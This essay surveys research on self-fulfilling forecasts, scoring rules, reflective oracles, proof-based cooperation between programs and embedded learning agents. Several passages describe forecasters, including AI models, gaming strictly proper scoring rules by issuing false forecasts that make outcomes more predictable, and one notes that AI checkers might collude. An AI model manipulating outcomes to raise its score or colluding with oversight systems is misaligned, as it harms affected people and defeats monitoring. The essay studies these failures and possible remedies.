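So far the forecaster has wanted a good outcome as well as an accurate forecast. It might seem safer to reward accuracy alone. Scoring rules such as squared error are *strictly proper*, meaning that a forecaster who can't influence an event expects her best score only when she reports her true probability. If the true chance is q, the expected squared error of a forecast p is

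(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first part measures how inaccurate the forecast is, and the second how unpredictable the event is. Normally the forecaster can reduce only the first, but if her forecast changes q, she can also reduce the second by making the event more predictable.

In the bank example of Oesterheld and colleagues, an accurate forecast of a 10% chance of a run has an expected squared error of 0.09. Forecasting a run with certainty raises its chance to 94.6% and lowers the expected error to 0.054, the minimum possible. An expert who cares only about her score would therefore announce a forecast she knows to be false and probably ruin the bank.

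They prove that for every strictly proper rule and every forecast other than 0% or 100%, there is a situation in which that forecast is the only accurate one but another has a better expected score. This can happen even when the true chance moves less than the forecast does. Suppose the only accurate forecast is 80%, and each percentage point the expert adds to it raises the true chance by a quarter of a point. Under squared error, her best forecast is 95%, which makes the true chance 83.75%. In general, if her best forecast under this rule is neither 0% nor 100%, its error equals its distance from 50% multiplied by the slope of b, the function from forecasts to true chances. Here that is 0.45 × 0.25, or 11.25 percentage points. If b is smooth and drawn at random in a suitably general way, there is zero probability that the best-scoring forecast is accurate and also neither 0% nor 100%. Chan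 (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already found that proper rules can reward manipulation in a simpler model, and constructed a class of rules that avoids this in that model.

When an event has only two possible outcomes, we can design a rule that makes the error as small as we like if we know a limit on the slope of b. The stakes under this rule grow exponentially with the forecast. If the slope never exceeds 1 and we want errors below one percentage point, the penalty for a small misreport is about 17 million times larger near a probability of two thirds than near one half. Oesterheld and his co-authors prove that any rule with such tight limits on error has a similar imbalance. Few organisers could afford to pay an expert under such a rule, and an AI model trained with it might learn to forecast well only where the stakes are high.

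Under the rule, the expert also prefers the fixed point with either the highest or the lowest probability of a run, depending on which way the stakes grow. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small, and when the forecast's influence is small, the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to that influence. In a simulation of 948 random cases with five outcomes, scored by squared error, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10. These were toy models and don't show how much influence real forecasters have.

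Their alternative is for the forecaster to ignore her own influence when she chooses a forecast. She treats the true chance as given, reports it, observes how it has changed, and reports again. The newspaper's repeated correction works this way, and a forecast at which it stops is ratifiable. Several ways of training a model do the same and reach accurate forecasts under suitable conditions. A prediction market also ends up close to a fixed point if each trader has little effect on the price. Oesterheld and colleagues think an AI forecaster of this kind could be safer because it doesn't choose an outcome in order to score well. But this also means that nobody chooses the outcome, so a newspaper that starts at 0.6 still ends up with a bank run.

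### Forecasts with conditions

Some situations allow no accurate forecast. Suppose a wave of infections is certain unless a government imposes social distancing, which always prevents it, and the government does so whenever forecasters give the wave a probability above one half. A high forecast then leads to distancing and no wave, while a low one leads to no distancing and a wave, so both are wrong. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij recommend forecasting each case separately in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025). Here, the forecasts would be that a wave is certain without distancing and impossible with it, which is true whatever the government does.

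This works because the forecast affects infections only through the government's decision. Boeken and his co-authors prove that this condition is necessary if we know only which things can influence which. Unless the facts named in the forecast block every route from the forecast to the outcome, no forecast can be accurate under some arrangement consistent with that knowledge. This result doesn't apply to the bank example because there we also know that b is continuous.

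Conditional forecasts make accuracy possible again, but they don't restore the forecaster's incentive to be accurate. As in a decision market, she may gain by influencing the choice, here by steering the government towards the decision with the more predictable result. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules can't in general prevent this, and they offer two repairs. The first applies when one person makes the decision. The forecaster's score can then combine that person's utility with a suitably scaled proper rule, provided the causal structure meets certain conditions. The second scores the forecaster on an unbiased estimate of the gap between her forecast and the chances it produces.

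A simple version of the second repair needs two independent outcomes of the same forecast. Suppose two identical banks each face a run with probability q once the forecast is out. Let y₁ and y₂ be 1 for a bank that suffers a run and 0 for one that doesn't, and charge the forecaster

(p − y₁)(p − y₂)

On average this penalty equals (p − q)², so she no longer gains by making events predictable. Every accurate forecast has an expected penalty of zero, so she has no reason to prefer one to another. It is hard to find a second bank whose fate depends on the forecast in the same way but does not depend on the first bank.

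Competition can remove the same incentive without a second outcome. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes asking two or more predictors about each possible action and rewarding each only for being more accurate than its rivals. With two predictors and squared error, each predictor's score is the other's error minus its own. The event's unpredictability adds equally to both errors, so it cancels out, and neither predictor gains by steering the decision towards a predictable action. In the earlier coin example, a trader profited by correcting coin B's estimate only as far as 56%, so that the organiser would flip it. Against a rival who reported the correct 44%, she would lose on average whenever the organiser flipped B.

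The organiser can then take the best action every time, without the random choices that Chen's method requires. *Joint Scoring Rules* also proves that only zero-sum competition makes this possible, and reports a toy experiment in which models trained to compete didn't learn to manipulate outcomes. Models that had already learned manipulation unlearned it faster under competition than when the experiment only removed the reward for it. Occasional random choices would still strengthen the incentive to be honest about the actions that the organiser doesn't take.

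## Programs that predict each other

When two programs predict each other, each needs the other's answer before it can give its own. They can't take turns as a newspaper and its readers do, where the newspaper can correct its forecast after seeing how readers respond.

The standard example is matching pennies. Programs A and B each choose heads or tails. A wins a dollar if the choices match, and B wins it if they differ. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, suppose that both programs have unlimited time and can read each other's source code. The obvious plan for A is to run B and pick the same side. B also starts by running A, so each simulation starts another and none of them ever finishes.

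A better method of prediction wouldn't help. If A definitely chooses heads and B can predict this, B chooses tails. A can predict that too, so it chooses tails. Starting from tails leads to the same contradiction, so there is no definite pair of choices that both programs could foresee. A halting oracle doesn't solve the problem either, because it can predict ordinary programs but not, in general, programs that consult the oracle.

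Game theory avoids the contradiction by letting players randomise. If A and B each toss a fair coin, neither can do better by changing only its own strategy, which makes the pair of strategies a *Nash equilibrium*. But game theory starts with a list of players and treats them as separate from the rest of the world. Fallenstein and her co-authors wanted agents that could treat other agents as ordinary parts of their environment, like rocks or clouds.

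### An oracle that can answer at random

Their solution is a *reflective oracle*, an idealised device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult it. Given a program M and a number p, the oracle answers whether M outputs 1 with probability above p:

- If P(M = 1) > p, it answers yes.
- If P(M = 1) < p, it answers no.
- If P(M = 1) = p, it may answer either way, at random.

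These rules apply to programs that are certain to stop and output 0 or 1.

A program L can be written to contradict the oracle. It queries the oracle about whether L itself outputs 1 with probability above 0.5, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability y, L outputs 1 with probability 1 − y.

- If 1 − y were above 0.5, the oracle would have to answer yes every time. Then y = 1, and L never outputs 1.
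- If 1 − y were below 0.5, the oracle would have to answer no every time. Then y = 0, and L always outputs 1.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so 1 − y = 0.5 and the oracle must return each answer half the time. Other programs can still predict L's output probabilistically. For example, if one queries whether L outputs 1 with probability above 0.4, the oracle always returns yes.

L resembles the sentence "this sentence has probability below one half", which fixed-point decision theory could handle only by replacing a sudden drop with a steep slope. A reflective oracle solves the same problem by randomising at exact equality. Fallenstein and colleagues use a generalisation of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to prove that some oracle satisfies the rules for every program at once.

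### From the oracle to Nash equilibrium

An agent can use the oracle to follow CDT without simulating anybody. Suppose it has two acts, 0 and 1, and its utilities lie between 0 and 1. It writes a program E that would work out what happens after each act, holding fixed whatever the act doesn't cause, and output 1 with probability

½ + ½ [u(act 1) − u(act 0)]

The program E outputs 1 with probability above one half exactly when act 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent asks the oracle whether that probability is above one half, and takes act 1 if the answer is yes and act 0 if it is no. The agent never runs E, so it can't get stuck in a loop.

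Suppose A and B play matching pennies, where winning is worth 1 and losing 0. Act 1 is heads, and A and B choose it with probabilities a and b. Heads wins for A with probability b and tails with probability 1 − b, so A's program E outputs 1 with probability b. B's corresponding program outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. If b were above one half, the oracle would make A choose heads every time. Then 1 − a would be 0, and the oracle would make B choose tails every time, so b would be 0, a contradiction. A similar contradiction follows if b is below one half. The oracle's answers are consistent only if A and B each choose heads half the time.

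This illustrates a general theorem that, in any game between agents of this kind, the probabilities of their actions form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle's answers follow its rules for the questions they ask. The oracle's random answers supply the randomness that game theorists normally attribute to the players.

Fallenstein and her co-authors compare this result to ratifiability. If B can predict A accurately, choosing heads isn't ratifiable for A, because once A decides on heads, A should expect B to choose tails. Tossing a coin is ratifiable, as it was for the man in Damascus when Death couldn't foresee the toss. B can't foresee the toss here because the oracle's answers to separate questions are assumed to be independent. B can find out that A is 50% likely to choose heads, but not how the oracle will answer A's next question. The model therefore excludes Schwarz's version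 of Death, who foresees how indecision will end.

Another limit of the construction is that the oracle needs unlimited computing power to answer correctly about every program. Fallenstein and colleagues show how to find suitable answers by solving an ordinary game when there are finitely many questions and the programs involved consult the oracle only about one another, a limited number of times. An agent in a complicated world would need much more than this method provides.

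The other limit is that many different oracles satisfy the rules. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road and pass safely only if both keep left or both keep right. There are three equilibria: both keep left, both keep right, or each chooses at random and they crash half the time. Each equilibrium is produced by some reflective oracle. Under fixed-point decision theory, an agent choosing among several accurate beliefs picks the one it likes best. With reflective oracles, all the agents share an oracle that already embodies one of the equilibria, and the theory doesn't determine which.

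### Cooperation by proof

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator loses 1. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. CDT agents with a reflective oracle therefore defect, even against exact copies of themselves.

The result can change if the players submit programs that read each other's code before acting. Changing one player's program may then change both players' acts, so each program is a condition of resolution for both payoffs. Moshe Tennenholtz, who introduced this kind of game in 2004, used a program that cooperates only if the opponent's code is identical to its own. If both players submit it, neither gains by switching, because a player who submits any other program faces defection and earns at most 0. The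 code must match exactly, however, so an extra space in one player's copy would end the cooperation.

A more robust program looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. When two such programs meet, each seems to be waiting for the other. Löb's theorem shows that they cooperate. Let P be the sentence "both programs cooperate", and suppose they search for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA):

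1. Suppose that PA proves P.
2. Then PA proves that B cooperates. A finds a proof of this, so A cooperates.
3. PA also proves that A cooperates, so B cooperates for the same reason.
4. So if PA proves P, then P is true.

PA can carry out this argument itself, so by Löb's theorem it proves P. Both programs find the proof they were searching for and cooperate. The argument doesn't require their code to match.

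The same kind of self-fulfilling proof led the agent in the five-and-ten problem to take the $5, but here it leads to the better result. A proof of mutual defection wouldn't be self-fulfilling in the same way. The programs defect only when they find no proof of cooperation, so PA would have to rule out proving both cooperation and defection, which would require proving its own consistency.

### What the bounded theorem adds

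These programs may have to search through infinitely many proofs, so against some opponents they would never act. A program that always finishes has to limit its search, say to proofs of at most k symbols. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study such a program, called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

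Two copies of DupocBot still cooperate under a limit of k symbols, provided k is large enough. This isn't obvious, because the proof might seem to have to say that DupocBot finds a proof that DupocBot finds a proof, and so on, which wouldn't fit into k symbols. Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem shows that a short enough proof exists. Let P(k) be a sentence that mentions the limit k. Suppose the system proves that, for all large enough k, P(k) is true if P(k) has a proof of at most k symbols. Then P(k) has such a proof for every k above some threshold.

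The proof fits because describing the limit takes less space than the limit allows. For example, writing one million in binary takes only 20 digits. As k grows, the length of the proofs checked in the argument grows only as fast as some power of the logarithm of k, so the proofs eventually fit.

The theorem guarantees cooperation for every large enough k but doesn't give the threshold. Even where the search is finite, it would be impractical to carry out. Duclaux and colleagues therefore determine what the programs do by proving theorems about them instead of running them.

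### Checking the proofs by machine

Earlier work on these programs left the proof system partly unspecified and assumed that it could check its own proofs efficiently. Duclaux and his co-authors specify a system, an extension of PA with symbols for "cooperate" and "defect", and prove a weaker property that is still enough for the bounded theorem. If a sentence has a proof of length n, the system can prove that such a proof exists in a number of symbols at most polynomial in n. Their results are written in Lean, a language whose software checks every step of a proof. AI models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines, about 96,000 of which concern this property. Readers have to trust ten definitions, a library of logic and Lean itself, but not the models.

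The work also settles what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, which cooperates unless it proves that its opponent will defect. Each program is the other with the words "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged. The proof system treats the two words symmetrically, so exchanging them throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore act in opposite ways when they meet. DupocBot cooperates only after proving that its opponent will, and the system proves only true statements, so DupocBot never cooperates with a defector. This means that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates for every limit k.

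Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in the proof that two DupocBots cooperate gives a proof that two CupodBots defect. CupodBot looks more trusting, since it cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, but with a large enough search limit it always finds such a proof against its twin. The act a program defaults to when its search fails therefore matters a great deal.

Critch, Dennis and Russell described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, you defect". Once k is large enough, it defects against everyone, even an opponent that always cooperates, although they said it would cooperate with that opponent. Suppose there is a short proof that the program defects. Then "I cooperate" is provably false, so the conditional is provably true whatever the opponent does, and the program finds a proof of it and defects. Since a short proof that the program defects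 would lead it to defect, the bounded theorem implies that it does.

Some encounters remain undecided because one program would have to prove that another's search fails, and that proof can be longer than the search limit. For example, suppose a program searches for a proof of up to k symbols that it will defect, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. Any such proof would be wrong, because finding it would make the program cooperate, so a system that proves only truths doesn't contain one. The search therefore fails and the program defects, which means that "this program defects" is true but has no proof within the limit.

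DupocBot faces this difficulty against a program that cooperates with everyone except CupodBot. That program will cooperate with DupocBot, but only after it fails to prove that DupocBot is CupodBot. DupocBot has to prove, within its own limit, that the program will fail. Showing that DupocBot can do this would settle an open question about how briefly a system can prove that it contains no short contradictions. Duclaux and his co-authors settle 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs. The other nine depend on questions of this kind.

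### How much the players need to see

The same researchers examined which programs players would choose from a set of eight. The resulting game has equilibria in which everyone cooperates, equilibria in which everyone defects, and one in which mutual cooperation happens 11 times in 18. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player chooses DupocBot with probability at least 1/9. The researchers also simulated populations in which programs that earn more become more common, and every population they sampled ended in full cooperation. In these calculations they assumed that proofs of failed searches never fit within the limit. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9% of populations ended in full cooperation.

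Real agents seldom see each other's exact code, so Duclaux and colleagues give each program only probabilities for which opponent it faces. A program cooperates if it gives enough probability to opponents with which it would cooperate. When programs required a probability of 80%, a signal about the opponent's behavior that removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent led to defection in every equilibrium. At 48%, full cooperation became possible, and every simulated population reached it. When programs required a probability of only 50%, removing 14% of the uncertainty was enough. These thresholds depend on the set of programs, and under the other assumption about failed searches, the change didn't happen at a single threshold.

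A theorem shows why some transparency is necessary. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent. Then any equilibrium in which players don't randomise has the same outcome as in the ordinary game, so both players defect. Duclaux and his co-authors don't think cooperation is always desirable, because AI systems that are supposed to check one another's work might collude instead.

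### An agent inside the world it predicts

Most agents have to learn about each other from experience instead of reading code. The best-known model of an ideal learner is Marcus Hutter's AIXI. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. But no computer program can generate AIXI's own behaviour, so if two AIXI agents meet, neither one's hypotheses include an environment that contains the other.

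*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why adding the missing hypothesis doesn't help. If A adds B's strategy to its list of hypotheses, A's predictions change, and so may its best strategy. B's list then lacks A's new strategy, and if B adds it, B's strategy may change too, and so on. The agents need a set of hypotheses that already includes the agents who use it, which is another fixed point.

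Wyeth and Hutter described a related failure in 2025. Their agent doesn't separate itself from its environment, and uses one set of hypotheses to predict both its own acts and what it observes. But it plans perfectly using those predictions, which none of the programs it uses as hypotheses can do, so its hypotheses don't include its own behaviour. They showed that it fails to learn from certain adversarial sequences of acts and observations that no computer could generate. Including an agent in its own model of the world therefore doesn't ensure that it can learn about itself.

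Meulemans and colleagues fix this by letting the hypotheses consult a reflective oracle. Their agents, and worlds that contain several of them, can then be written as programs that use the same oracle. Each agent therefore gives the true world nonzero probability, and its predictions along the actual course of events become accurate in the long run. It can learn to predict agents that are predicting it, and it doesn't need to simulate them to do so. Meulemans and colleagues also devise an alternative to the oracle, a predictor whose hypotheses are programs that can consult the predictor itself.

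They call each hypothesis a *universe*, because it generates the agent's acts as well as its observations. The agent follows EDT. To evaluate an act, it conditions on taking that act, which gives more weight to universes in which the agent would take it, and then calculates its expected reward from the new weights.

Suppose the agent plays one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs given earlier. It thinks it 60% likely that the opponent is an exact copy, which will act as it does, and 40% likely that the opponent is unrelated and equally likely to cooperate or defect. It also starts out equally uncertain about its own act in either case. The probability that the two acts match is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, whichever act it takes, so

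V(cooperate) = 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−1) = 1.4

V(defect) = 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.6

The agent cooperates, and would do so whenever it thought a copy more than one third likely.

An agent that prefers simple hypotheses has some reason to expect copies of itself. If describing each of two unrelated agents takes 1,000 bits, describing a world that contains both takes about 2,000. Describing a world with two copies of one agent takes little more than 1,000, so the agent initially gives that world far more weight. Meulemans and colleagues prove that this kind of simplicity weighting always makes an agent's own strategy evidence about its environment, whichever programming language is used to measure simplicity. For some strategies and environments, the connection is as strong as we like. The agent won't necessarily suspect every opponent of being a copy, however, and the researchers note that beliefs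 connecting its strategy to its environment sometimes lead to exactly the same predictions as beliefs that treat the two as independent.

### Can it replace functional decision theory?

Meulemans and his co-authors claim that their framework captures "some of the core intuitions" of functional decision theory (FDT) without using logical counterfactuals. Their agent doesn't know which program it is, so it can consider which universes are consistent with each act without supposing that any program returns something other than its actual output.

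The claim holds in the case they emphasise, a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy. The agent cooperates, as an FDT agent would, and nobody has to tell it which parts of the world are copies of it. But EDT also recommends cooperating there, so testing the claim requires problems where EDT and FDT disagree.

FDT and the embedded agent can disagree on the smoking problem, in which a gene causes both the desire to smoke and lung cancer. FDT permits smoking, but the embedded agent may refuse because it is more likely to have the gene in universes where it smokes. Its method gives this correlation the same weight as a correlation between copies. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that the connection between an agent's strategy and its environment needn't come from a similarity in how they work.

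EDT and FDT also disagree in transparent Newcomb and the counterfactual mugging. FDT chooses a rule without regard to what the agent has observed, so it recommends taking one box in the first and paying in the second. The embedded agent has already updated on what it sees, so it takes both boxes and refuses to pay. Meulemans and his co-authors say they set aside FDT, and a version of EDT that chooses whole policies, because both were hard to formalise in their setting.

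The problem that logical counterfactuals were meant to solve also remains in another form. The agent can condition on an act only if the act has a positive probability, so the framework requires it to keep some doubt about what it will do after every possible history. As it learns to predict itself, the acts it never takes become very unlikely, and its estimates of them depend on the strange universes in which it might still take them. Demski and Garrabrant's agent had the same problem when it expected to go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits.

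Suppose the embedded agent faces the five-and-ten problem and doesn't know what the notes are worth. Of the weight it gives to universes in which it takes the $10 note, 90% is on those where the note is worthless. It expects $1 from taking the $10 note, so it takes the $5 note and learns nothing about what the other would have paid. If it expects the same next time, it can repeat the mistake forever, even if the true universe was among its hypotheses from the start.

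Meulemans and colleagues prove that such traps can sustain almost any behaviour. For any deterministic strategy and environment, there are beliefs under which following that strategy looks best, because the agent would take any deviation as a sign that its universe has low rewards. A preference for simple hypotheses doesn't fully prevent this. If the agent plans only a fixed number of steps ahead, an unfortunate choice of programming language for measuring simplicity can keep it from ever settling on the strategy that is best according to its own predictions. Meulemans and colleagues suggest more active exploration, such as picking a hypothesis at random and acting as if it were true, but warn that random experiments can also leave an agent permanently unable to act.
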